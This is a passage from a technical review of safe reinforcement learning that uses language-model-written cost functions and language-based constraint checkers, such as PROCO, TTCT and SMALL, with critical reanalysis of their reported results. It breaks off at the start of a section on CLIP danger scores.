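As a rough estimate, suppose a search has three rounds with five candidates each. That makes 18 agents. If each trains for 100,000 steps before evaluation, the search takes 1.8 million steps, compared with a million for a single ordinary run. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so this is at least 1,800 episodes. If the agents enter hazards as often as a trained PPO policy does, they cause about 400 exposures. The finished policy causes about 0.2 fewer exposures per episode than PPO, so it would need to run for about 2,000 episodes to offset those from the search. If each agent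 instead trained for a million steps before evaluation, the search would cause about 4,000 exposures, and offsetting them would take 18,000 episodes.

These figures are only illustrative, since the quality of a candidate cost function could affect its agent's safety from early in training. They do show that early evaluation reduces danger as well as computing time, because it ends training before each candidate's agent has had many chances to enter a hazard. The final policy is slightly less safe (0.023 exposures per episode instead of none), but early evaluation could easily be the better choice on a physical robot.

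Training time is a poor substitute for a count of exposures, because training candidates in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the number of collisions. The late searches took only 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as a single PPO run. Training several candidates one after another should have taken several times as long, so the system probably trained them in parallel, or the figure leaves out part of the search.

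As with AutoCost, a designer could run the search in a simulator and give a physical robot only the finished cost function, but E2CFD's experiments don't test this either. Another option is offline learning. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a language model to write a deliberately cautious cost function for this setting.

### Training violations in a power network

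*RL2* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the closest successor to E2CFD, does report violations during training. It trains agents to run a simulated electricity distribution network as cheaply as possible. The agent controls diesel generators, solar panels and batteries. It must keep the voltage at every node between 0.95 and 1.05 times its standard value, and the power on every line below the line's capacity. Equipment limits are easier to enforce, because the designers exclude impossible settings from the agent's actions.

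The language model qwen-max writes one penalty function for voltage and another for line power. As in E2CFD, the penalties go straight into the reward, with no budget. An automatic check runs the code on a list of voltages and line loads to see whether the penalty grows as the violation gets worse. After training, the system tests the agent on a typical day and counts its violations. It labels the penalties "good" or "bad" by comparing this count with a fixed threshold, so the feedback doesn't depend on a score that the model made up. The model then writes new penalties.

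The first penalties had the correct limits and passed the check, but agents trained on them still committed many violations during and after training. In the larger of two networks, with 69 nodes, the violation rate even rose as training went on. This happened because a penalty can grow with the violation, as it should, and still be too small. For example, a voltage penalty of 10 times the excess is 0.1 for an excess of 0.01 and 0.2 for an excess of 0.02, so it passes the check. But the agent will still let the voltage go 0.02 too high if that saves 0.5 in operating costs.

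The reward also averages the voltage penalty over all nodes, so a violation at a single node counts for 1/33 of its full value in the smaller network and 1/69 in the larger one. This may partly explain why the first penalties did worse in the larger network, although the paper doesn't test this. A Lagrangian method would have raised the penalty when violations exceeded the budget, without needing a language model to rewrite the code.

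After several rounds of rewriting, violations fell substantially, with little increase in operating cost. In the smaller network, penalties from the middle of the process already gave a much lower violation rate. These results, from five seeds, are evidence that a better LLM-written penalty can make an agent safer both during and after training. But the agents used to test the earlier penalties had already committed their violations. Each agent trains for 500 episodes of one simulated day each, so every rewrite follows about 16 months of simulated operation. No operator could do this on a live network, and Yang and colleagues did all of it in simulation.

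### Collisions under LLM-written driving rewards

Papers test LLM-written rewards on task success much more often than on accidents. For example, the refinement loop in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* evaluates each function by success rate and reward. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) is an exception. It compares its method, which uses a vision-language model to assess danger from images, with several rewards for a simulated car. Two of them come from Revolve, an evolutionary search over LLM-written reward code. ChatScene-PPO and Chen-SAC use human-written rewards.

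| Method | Training episodes with a collision | Collisions per km in training | Collision speed on new routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolve | 77% | 1.18 | 10.3 km/h |
| Revolve-auto | 93% | 0.81 | 7.8 km/h |
| ChatScene-PPO | 82% | 1.66 | 6.1 km/h |
| Chen-SAC | 29% | 2.71 | 16.0 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 19% | 1.61 | 1.8 km/h |

The Revolve cars crashed in a large share of episodes, and that share didn't fall during training. *DriveVLM-RL* concludes that LLM-written reward code can't reliably encode safe driving. Yet Revolve-auto had the fewest collisions per kilometre of all the methods compared, and Revolve had the second fewest. The two measures differ partly because the Revolve cars drove much further per episode than Chen-SAC's, so they had more opportunities to crash in each one. The measures are also hard to reconcile for DriveVLM-RL's own car. It drove about 1.35 km per episode and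 crashed in 19% of episodes, which suggests roughly 0.14 collisions per kilometre if each of those episodes had one collision, but the reported figure is 1.61. The paper may average the two measures over different parts of training.

The paper attributes Revolve's collisions to the inability of fixed code to respond to a changing scene. But Chen-SAC's reward is also a fixed formula, and its car crashed in far fewer episodes than either Revolve car. The developers of a competing method ran the comparison, with only three seeds, so the results don't show that a language model writes more dangerous driving rewards than a person does. Revolve's rewards may just have given progress too much weight relative to collisions, the same kind of error as in the first penalties for the power network.

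## Cost code checked against recorded data

E2CFD tests each draft cost function by training an agent on it, and that agent can do harm while it learns. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, by Xue, Yuan and colleagues, introduces PROCO, an algorithm that instead tests the draft on recorded data and then trains the policy offline.

Offline methods usually learn about danger from recordings of violations, and *V-OCBF* (2025) notes that they often struggle when these are rare or missing. Such recordings are likely to be rare for a dangerous machine, because an operator who sees a robot about to hit something will stop it. The recording then ends in a state with zero cost, although the robot would have crashed a moment later. PROCO is designed for data of this kind.

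### Infeasible states in a clean record

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain infeasible states with a car that approaches an obstacle and can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs v²/20 metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second it needs 20 metres. If it is 15 metres away at that speed, then even at full braking it will hit the obstacle one second later, still moving at 10 metres per second. The simulation has ten steps per second, so ten states in a row have zero cost although the collision is already certain.

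PROCO's main version builds on FISOR, an offline algorithm introduced in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024). FISOR classifies states as feasible or infeasible. In a feasible state, the policy imitates recorded actions that earn high reward and don't lead to an infeasible state. In an infeasible state, it imitates the actions that do most to limit the violation, regardless of reward.

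### The reachability update

FISOR finds the feasible states with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering. Each state has a label h, which is positive if the state breaks the safety rule and zero or negative if it doesn't. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min over policies of [ max over t of h(sₜ) ]

The maximum selects the worst moment of a trip, and the minimum selects the policy whose worst moment is least bad. Some policy can avoid a violation forever if and only if V(s) is zero or less.

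FISOR can't try out policies, so it estimates V from recorded transitions, each of which has a state s, an action a and a next state s′. It repeatedly applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V(s′) },  with V(s′) = min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

*λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that Fisac and colleagues added the discount factor γ because the undiscounted update isn't guaranteed to converge. The result gets closer to the true V as γ approaches 1.

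*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows FISOR in labelling safe states −1 and unsafe states 25. With these labels and γ = 0.99, the car's value at the collision is 25. One step earlier, it is 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 25 = 24.74, and ten steps earlier it is 22.5. A state from which the car can stop in time has a value of −1. But if the recording contains no collision, every label is −1, so the update gives −1 everywhere and FISOR treats all the recorded states as feasible.

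In practice, FISOR uses an expectile of the recorded actions' values instead of the minimum over all possible actions, because its estimates for actions missing from the data are unreliable. An expectile is a weighted average, and FISOR's usual setting gives low values nine times the weight of high ones. The test is still strict. If a state's safe actions have a value of −1 and its unsafe actions have a value of 25, about three quarters of the actions must be safe before the state counts as feasible. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also found FISOR cautious. When they trained it on a simulated car steering around an obstacle, it classified 5.5% of feasible states as infeasible and no infeasible states as feasible.

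### Writing and testing the cost function

PROCO uses a language model to supply the missing unsafe labels. The prompt defines each number in the robot's observation, gives the safety rule in plain language, and includes instructions to write a Python function that returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones. The function is meant to be slightly more conservative than the rule, so that near-violations also count as unsafe.

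The function then has to pass two tests. It must flag all of the recorded unsafe samples, of which there are up to 100, and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it fails, the model receives the result and writes another version, with at most ten queries in total. This is much faster than training an agent on each draft. In one timing test, ten rounds took 12 minutes.

One of the tasks is to push a box without coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. GPT o4-mini wrote three versions:

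| Version | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | accepted |

The first version gave hazards no margin, despite the instruction to be conservative. The later rounds only adjusted two distances, which a simple search program could have done without a language model. The resulting margin cost is like the one for the hazard circle and has the same weakness of ignoring the robot's speed.

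Tests on data can also reveal errors that aren't visible in the code. Walker2d, a two-legged robot, had to stay below a speed of 2.3415. The model's first function flagged anything within 5% of the limit, which looks stricter than the rule, but it missed two of the 100 unsafe samples. It may have missed them because the robot's observation gives its speed at the end of a time step, and the robot was moving faster during the step. A 10% margin still missed one sample, so the model widened it to 15%.

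The test on safe samples is less informative, because the range of 10% to 30% is a setting and not a measure of danger. A function would need a very wide margin to flag 10% of the data if the recorded robot spent most of its time in open space, but a tiny margin might flag 30% if the robot was mostly squeezing between pillars. If no version passes both tests within the query limit, PROCO uses the one that flags the most unsafe samples and comes closest to the range for safe ones, so the function it uses may fail the test on unsafe samples.

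### Simulated violations

PROCO relabels the recorded data with the accepted function, so some of the states that were safe under the original rule now count as unsafe. It also trains seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the five most accurate. Starting from recorded states, it simulates the current policy's actions with some random noise added. If any of the five predicted next states is unsafe, the simulated step joins the data for estimating feasibility. The update for these steps uses the worst prediction:

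Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), max over predicted s′ of V(s′) }

PROCO discards simulated steps that end safely. This makes unsafe actions more common in the data, so the expectile may classify a state as infeasible even if it has many safe actions. PROCO never uses simulated steps to estimate reward or to train the policy directly. When Xue and colleagues used them for these purposes too, mean reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the lowest reward in the data and 1 is the highest.

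A wider danger zone reduces the effect of errors in the model because the simulation reaches the zone sooner. Consider the car that is 15 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Under full braking, it takes ten steps to reach the obstacle, but only six to come within 5 metres of it and three to come within 10 metres. Errors accumulate with each predicted step, so a three-step prediction is more reliable than a ten-step one. Xue and colleagues derive a lower bound on the estimated value of an infeasible state that is t steps from a violation:

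Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − γᵗ)h_min + γᵗ E[hₜ] − γᵗ · t · K · δ

Here h_min is the label of a safe state, E[hₜ] is the expected label after t steps, δ measures the model's error per step, and K limits how much an error in the predicted states can change the expected label. The state is certain to count as infeasible only if the right-hand side is positive. With labels of −1 and 25 and γ = 0.99, this requires Kδ to be below 2.5 for the ten-step prediction and below 8.3 for the three-step one.

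However, this also forbids some good states. For example, a car parked 8 metres from the obstacle is safe but violates the 10-metre rule.

By default, PROCO simulates only one step from each recorded state. Information about danger reaches states further away only through recorded transitions. Simulating five steps raised the mean cost from 0.60 to 4.41 (in units of 10 per episode). Nearly all of the increase came from navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict. Five-step simulations did no harm on the speed-limit tasks.

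### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 12 navigation tasks and five speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with three seeds each. They removed the unsafe data from an existing dataset, except for 100 unsafe samples per task that they kept for testing the cost functions. They combined PROCO with FISOR and two other offline algorithms, LSPC and CAPS. LSPC, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learns to generate safe actions and then looks for ones with high reward. CAPS learns several candidate actions for each state and picks one that meets the cost limit.

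| Base algorithm | Mean cost, alone | Mean cost, with PROCO | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Mean reward, alone | Mean reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

These costs are the true cost per episode divided by 10, and a task counts as safe if this scaled cost is at most 1. A "safe" policy can therefore have a true cost of 10 per episode, although the paper's stated aim is zero. With FISOR as the base, PROCO's true cost averaged 6 per episode. The paper gives the safety improvements as 1,011%, 427% and 555%, but these are differences in the scaled cost multiplied by 100. The ordinary percentage reductions in cost are 94%, 86% and 79%.

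That is still a large reduction. Without PROCO, a policy that only imitated the violation-free data had a mean cost of 4.44 and wasn't safe on any task. FISOR did worse than imitation because it optimized for reward while treating every recorded state as feasible. Even with a tenth of the deleted unsafe data restored, FISOR's mean cost was still about 6.9, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO.

The loss of reward is also large. In seven of the 15 safe tasks, FISOR with PROCO earned a reward below 0.1, so some of these robots may be doing very little. Zheng and colleagues trained FISOR on data that included violations, and nine of their tasks also appear in the PROCO experiments. On those nine, their version had a mean cost of 0.35 and a mean reward of 0.30, while FISOR with PROCO had a mean cost of 0.36 and a mean reward of 0.15. The training settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but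 it suggests that PROCO can match the safety of an algorithm trained on plenty of recorded violations while earning about half the reward. Part of the low reward comes from FISOR itself, which earned almost nothing on the car's button-pressing tasks even when its training data included violations.

### Conservatism, feedback and the choice of language model

Xue and colleagues also removed parts of PROCO one at a time, with FISOR as the base:

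| Version | Mean cost | Safe tasks | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PROCO | 0.60 | 15 | 0.14 |
| No instruction to be conservative | 1.51 | 10 | 0.17 |
| No tests or feedback | 1.45 | 8 | 0.15 |
| No simulated steps | 1.27 | 7 | 0.19 |
| No relabelling of recorded data | 1.01 | 9 | 0.17 |

Each part helps, but even the worst of these versions has a far lower cost than FISOR alone. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having a reasonable cost function, even an untested one. Testing helps with the rest of the improvement, which determines whether many tasks count as safe. One round of feedback lowered the mean cost only from 1.45 to 1.35, while up to ten rounds lowered it to 0.60.

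GPT o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro led to almost the same mean cost, 0.60 and 0.61. DeepSeek R1 did worse, at 0.97. Fifteen tasks were safe with o4-mini, 12 with Gemini and 10 with R1. Gemini missed the limit on two tasks by less than 0.05, so its difference from o4-mini could easily be due to chance. Mean reward was 0.14 with all three.

The experiments don't include a cost function written by a person. Xue and colleagues say that an expert could write the function and refine it with the same feedback, and that the language model's advantage is that it saves labour. The model wouldn't save much labour for a rule like "stay 0.45 metres from hazards". The method also requires the agent to observe everything the cost depends on. It can't work directly from camera images, because the model has to write code that computes the cost from the observation.

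### What the theorems assume

Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO recognises every infeasible state if γ is close enough to 1, assuming that every infeasible state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps and that the true next state is always among the model's predictions. With five predictions of a continuous state, the second assumption is almost never exactly true, as they acknowledge. The proof also relies on simulating every combination of predictions until the violation. For the car ten steps from a collision, that would be 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, paths, whereas the working algorithm simulates one step at a time. The bound with δ above allows for an inaccurate model, but it then guarantees less.

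These results cover only infeasible states. A cost function that flagged every state as unsafe would also satisfy them, but it would leave the robot no feasible states in which to pursue reward.

According to another theorem, which makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, adding PROCO either doesn't lower a recorded state's estimated value or leaves it positive, so PROCO shouldn't make a policy less safe by underestimating danger. The proof treats the expectile as a quantile, but an expectile depends on how large the values are as well as how many are positive, so the argument doesn't fully apply to the algorithm as used.

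Even if the theorem holds, it covers only estimates at recorded states, not the trained policy's behavior. On the Walker2d task, LSPC and CAPS were safe without PROCO, with costs of 0.00 and 0.39. With PROCO, their costs rose to 2.08 and 2.83, and neither was safe.

Like a shield's guarantees, all of these depend on the rule being right. If the language model left out the pillars, the test on unsafe samples would catch the omission only if the samples included a pillar collision. Even a perfect score on 100 samples does not rule out rare errors.

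### The 100 unsafe samples

PROCO causes no violations while it trains, but someone or something has to cause the violations in the 100 samples. A few incidents may be enough, because each sample is a single time step. Two of the delivery robot's 50-step slips would supply all 100, though they would cover only two situations. For some rules, an engineer could also stage the samples, for example by placing a switched-off robot against a pillar and recording its sensor readings. This wouldn't be an option when the unsafe state is itself the harm, such as a collision with a person at speed.

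The version without tests or feedback is the closest the experiments come to learning without recorded violations. It was safe on eight tasks instead of 15. However, it also left out the test on safe samples, which can be run without recorded violations, so a version that kept that test might do better. In the box-pushing example, all the feedback concerned safe samples.

The remaining safe data also depends on earlier violations. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, created the original dataset by training agents in simulation under various cost limits, and those agents often broke the rules. Many of the safe states left after the unsafe data were deleted probably came from just before or after a violation. These states help PROCO because a one-step simulation from them can reach an unsafe state. A careful human operator would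 record fewer of them. Xue and colleagues designed PROCO for recordings from an operator who stops the robot in time, but they haven't tested it on such recordings.

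## Language models that score behaviour against written rules

E2CFD and PROCO use a language model only to write code, so every new rule needs a new program. This is a nuisance if users often change the rules, and some rules are short in English but clumsy in mathematics. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, give the example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". As a formula, it becomes

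Σₜ 1[sₜ is lava] · 1[no earlier state was water] = 0

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Some methods translate sentences into formal logic for this purpose. Another option is to leave the rule as a sentence and have a trained model compare it with the agent's behaviour at every step. One model can then produce the cost for hundreds of rules.

### From a trained interpreter to pretrained models

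Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called HazardWorld, in which an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a grid with squares of lava, water and grass. A second version uses a Safety Gym robot. Crowd workers supplied 3,365 usable rules. Some limit how often the agent may enter a type of square, some set a minimum distance, and some take effect only after a certain event.

The agent has a constraint interpreter, a small neural network trained from scratch. It reads the rule and the 7-by-7 patch of grid the agent can see, marks the squares the rule forbids, and predicts how many violations the rule allows. The policy network receives this map of forbidden squares as an input, and the map also supplies the cost during training.

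Yang and colleagues trained the interpreter on 5,000 episodes from a random agent, using the true cost to work out the correct map for each rule, so somebody still had to code that cost. The interpreter becomes useful when a user words a rule in a new way. With unseen sentences and a changed reward, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. However, those sentences expressed the same constraints as in training, so this didn't test whether the interpreter could understand a new kind of rule.

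Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the need for the true cost by using models that had already learned from large amounts of text. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 condenses the user's rule into a short, clear sentence.
2. A hand-written program describes the agent's current situation in a sentence, using templates.
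3. A small language model turns both sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. If the similarity of the two embeddings is above a threshold, the cost is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

PPO-Lagrangian then trains the agent on this cost. Before that, Lou and colleagues tuned the small model on pairs of rules so that rules with the same prohibition had similar embeddings. On one grid layout, the tuned method caught 98% of violations, and 90% of the steps it flagged were real violations. On a harder layout, with a single safe path through lava, condensing the rule reduced violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode.

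They also asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether each situation broke the rule. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations than GPT-3.5, but agents trained on its answers still did worse than those trained on embedding similarity. Both models are several generations old, and a current one would probably judge such simple situations much better.

In some tasks, the agents were safer than agents trained on the true cost. Lou and colleagues suggest this may be because the method sometimes flags risky but permitted actions, such as walking along the edge of a hazard. These false alarms would then act like the margin cost around the hazard circle. If so, the agents were safer because errors in the cost happened to make them more cautious, which a designer can't count on in a new environment.

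### Rules about whole trajectories

Lou's method judges one moment at a time, so it can't enforce "don't touch lava more than three times". Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, address this with the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator, or TTCT. They wrote over 200 rules of four types:

- Quantitative rules limit how often something may happen.
- Sequential rules forbid one event after another, such as stepping on grass after touching lava.
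- Relational rules set a distance, such as 0.25 from a hazard.
- Mathematical rules require arithmetic. For example, the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass, and must not die.

TTCT learns from trajectories that a random agent produced. A template-based program describes each trajectory as a violation of some rule, and the trajectory stops at the step where the violation happens. The language model BERT embeds the rule, and a second network embeds the agent's observations and actions up to the current step. Training makes the two embeddings similar if the trajectory breaks the rule and dissimilar if it doesn't. It also lowers the similarity at every step before the violation, so a high similarity means that the agent has just broken the rule.

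On test pairs of trajectories and rules, TTCT was 98% accurate and caught 98% of violations, but about one in five of the pairs it flagged was not a violation. These figures imply that only about 8% of the pairs were violations, so a program that always predicted "no violation" would still have been 92% accurate.

Detection alone would still give a sparse cost, so TTCT adds warnings:

ĉₜ = 1 if the similarity is at least β; otherwise a predicted warning between 0 and 1

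Here β is the threshold for a violation. One network predicts each warning from the rule and the trajectory so far. During training, the warnings before a violation have to add up to a total that a separate network predicts from the rule alone. Nothing ties that total to real danger, and the two networks would be perfectly consistent if both always predicted nearly zero. The warnings are still sensible in the examples that Dong and colleagues show. For a rule that allows eight touches of lava, the warning is highest at the eighth. This may be because the warning network's input is scaled by the similarity between the trajectory and the rule.

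*Redistribution-based Cost Inference*, the offline method that spreads a cost over earlier steps, keeps the total unchanged. TTCT doesn't. Suppose the rule is not to step on grass after touching lava, and the agent breaks it. The three costs might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Step | True cost | Redistributed cost | TTCT cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Lava | 0 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
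| Floor next to grass | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Grass | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.32 |

If the agent turns away from the grass at the last moment, its true cost is 0. The redistributed cost also returns to 0 because later steps get negative costs, but the TTCT cost is at least 0.32 because TTCT's warnings can't be negative. With a budget of 0.1, the agent couldn't touch lava on every trip, although the rule allows it.

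### Early warnings compared with the true cost

Dong and colleagues tested TTCT on the HazardWorld grid and on a robot navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium. Each episode came with one rule and ended as soon as the agent broke it. The average true cost is therefore the share of episodes with a violation. They trained three constrained algorithms on the true cost, on the full TTCT cost, and on TTCT without warnings:

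| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT | TTCT without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| Grid, PPO with PID | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 43% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% | 35% |
| Robot, PPO with PID | 35% | 11% | 29% |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 10% | 23% |
| Average | 44% | 24% | 40% |

Training with TTCT led to fewer violations than training with the true cost in all six comparisons, and about a quarter as many in the best case. Reward was almost the same in five comparisons and higher with TTCT in the sixth. Plain PPO, which ignores the rules, broke them in 88% of grid episodes and 32% of robot episodes. On the robot task, two of the three algorithms trained with the true cost broke the rules slightly more often than plain PPO, although these results varied a lot between runs.

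The true cost is correct by definition, because the hand-written checks that produce it are also used to count violations in the experiment. TTCT's advantage therefore can't come from a more accurate cost. However, the true cost stays at zero until the episode is over, while TTCT's warnings give a signal before the violation. Without the warnings, about four fifths of the reduction in violations disappears on average. FOCOPS on the robot task is an exception, since its violation rate fell from 41% to 23% even without them.

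Part of the benefit could also come from the higher totals, which make the same budget stricter. An experiment that spread the true cost over earlier steps would help separate these explanations, but Dong and colleagues didn't include one. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* provides the closest evidence, because its method keeps the total cost unchanged and uses no language model. On highway driving and a robot arm task, the method cut violation rates to roughly a fifth without a statistically significant loss of reward. An agent trained by the same offline algorithm on the original sparse labels had more violations.

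The paper also maps the costs that the networks learned to predict on the highway. With sparse labels, the predicted cost was close to zero even when the car was already dangerously near another vehicle, whereas with redistributed labels it rose gradually as the car approached traffic. Violations also increased less with the redistributed cost than with the sparse cost when the experimenters moved the marked violation by up to 15 steps or gave 20% of trajectories the wrong label.

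Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, obtain a dense cost for an agent that learns by acting. A person or a monitor only has to mark whole trajectories, or parts of them, as acceptable or not. A network then estimates the probability that a trajectory is still acceptable after each step, as a product of one factor per step:

P(still acceptable after step t) = p₀ · p₁ · … · pₜ

If the probability falls from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.45, then to 0.09, the factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the method assigns most of the blame to the last step. No factor can exceed 1, because a later action can't undo a violation. On 12 simulated tasks, the method reliably learned policies that satisfied the hidden limits without access to the cost function or the budget, but it needs rejected trajectories to learn from.

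TTCT's large improvement over the true cost is therefore mostly evidence for warning the agent early, and a designer with a single fixed rule could probably get much of it without a language model. The language model helps more when there are many rules. One trained TTCT handled all the rule types. It also worked without further training on a new grid with a wall of lava and one gap, where agents trained with it had about as few violations as agents trained on the true cost.

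### Several agents and a yes-or-no check

An embedding measures whether two texts are about the same thing, which isn't the same as whether one describes a violation of the other. "A blue hazard zone is 3 metres to the north" is close in meaning to "avoid the blue hazard zone", but an agent in that position has done nothing wrong. Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, add a second check for this reason. Their method, SMALL, trains teams of agents and gives each agent i this cost at each step t:

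ĉᵢₜ = vᵢₜ · max(0, similarity score of the rule and the description)

The flag vᵢₜ is 1 if a language model answers that the agent is violating the rule, and 0 if it answers that the agent isn't. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, is tiny by current standards, so running it at every step takes fairly little compute. As in Lou's method, a larger model first condenses the rule.

If the flag is 0, the cost is 0 however close the hazard is, so SMALL gives no early warning. If the flag is 1, the cost depends on how similar the two texts are, which is a strange measure of harm. A violation with a similarity of 0.8 gets twice the cost of one with 0.4, even if only the wording of their descriptions differs.

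Wang and colleagues tested SMALL on their own benchmark, LaMaSafe, which has three environments. In the first, two agents look for balls on a grid with lava, water and grass. In the second, robots have to reach their goals without touching hazards, vases or each other. In the third, five learning cars share a motorway with five other cars and have to follow one of four rules from the UK Highway Code. The true cost in this third environment is 1 for a rule violation and 5 for a collision.

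SMALL reduced violations in all three environments. Reward was mostly similar to that of the underlying algorithms, but in some motorway tests it was 10% to 15% lower. Wang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of SMALL on a navigation task with two ant-like robots:

| Version | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, the underlying algorithm | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Without the yes-or-no flag | 5.1 | 4.8 |
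| Without the language model that sets the flag | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| Without tuning the embeddings | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Without the program that describes the state | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| With a random embedding for the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |

SMALL's cost was 74% lower than HAPPO's. But HAPPO received only the embedded rule and had no cost to learn from, so this shows only that some cost is better than none. The experiments don't compare SMALL with an agent trained on the true cost, or on a cost computed by a few lines of hand-written code. With three seeds per method, the evidence for the smaller differences in the table is also weak.

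Removing the flag made the robots slightly safer but cut their reward by more than half. Without the flag, every mention of a nearby hazard could add cost, so the robots became overcautious. This is hard to reconcile with the next row, where the language model was removed. That should also remove the flag, yet reward was as high as HAPPO's. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The result with random embeddings is weaker evidence than the paper claims that SMALL works because it understands language. A random list of numbers usually has almost no similarity to the embedding of any description, so the cost would be close to zero whatever the flag was, and the robots would learn with practically no safety signal. A better test would be to give SMALL the embedding of a different rule and check whether the robots followed that rule instead.

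### What the cost needs before training starts

Lou's method and SMALL both depend on a program that turns the state into text. To write "the agent is standing on lava", the program must detect that this is true, which is most of what a cost function for that rule would have to do. The language model then has to match the word "lava" in the description with the word "lava" in the rule. Using text still saves effort when many rules share one program, as with the 20 rules that Lou and colleagues used for each task. But if the program's templates don't cover wet floors, the rule "don't drive on wet floors" will have no effect, however good the language model is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-written program may fail if the format of the observations changes.

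TTCT reads observations and actions directly, so it doesn't need a text description while the agent trains. It needs hand-written templates earlier, to describe its own training data. The experiments also needed a hand-written check for each rule. TTCT's cost doesn't use these checks, but the environment still ends the episode after a violation. The agent therefore loses any reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode, which is a second safety signal that a robot in an ordinary building wouldn't get.

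The methods also differ in how many violations must occur before the cost function can be used. Every trajectory in TTCT's training pairs ends in a violation. The interpreter from 2020 first needs a random agent to wander among the hazards. Lou's method and SMALL tune their embeddings on text alone, so their costs are available before the agent acts. But if the cost is sparse, the agent still has to step on lava to learn that this is forbidden, although the language model could have supplied that information beforehand.

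Yang and colleagues give the fullest account of violations during training, because their curves include the random episodes used to train the interpreter. These took up to a million steps, compared with 25 million for training the policy. They report that the agent stayed within its limits during policy training while its reward improved. Lou's and Dong's teams both plot the cost per episode during training, but neither gives a total. Dong's curves show that early warnings also matter during training, since the violation rates of PID and FOCOPS on the robot task rose over time when they used the true cost. Those curves leave out the random trajectories from which TTCT learned. Wang and colleagues report only summary costs for SMALL, so their results don't show how many violations occurred during training.

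As with AutoCost and E2CFD, a designer could give a physical robot only the finished TTCT cost. The test on the new lava grid is a small step towards this, but it was also a simulation and used the same kinds of squares. A physical robot would have to recognise hazards from its sensors before any template could describe them, unless a vision-language model scored the camera images directly.

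## Vision-language models as danger signals

If a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can judge the camera image directly, the designer doesn't need a program that describes the scene in words. The designer could write "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and score the danger in each video frame by how well the frame matches that sentence. In most driving simulators, the cost is zero until contact. The danger score might rise before the crash, because a car heading for a barrier looks different from one in the middle of the track.

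*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) introduced VLM-Safe-RL, a method based on this idea, and reported that the signal warned of collisions and made cars safer. Tetteh and Fleming's two re-examinations of the method, published that September and October, contradicted most of those claims.

### Scoring a frame against captions

VLM-Safe-RL uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding. OpenAI trained them together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. VLM-Safe-RL keeps CLIP frozen, so training the driving agent doesn't change it. CLIP is also small, and it scores a frame in under 10 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

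For a simulated racing car, Tetteh and Fleming wrote four safe captions, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four danger captions. The program measures how similar each frame's embedding is to each caption's, averages the similarities within each group, and computes four numbers:

- safe score = (1 + average similarity to the safe captions) / 2
- danger score = (1 + average similarity to the danger captions) / 2
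- margin m = average safe similarity − average danger similarity
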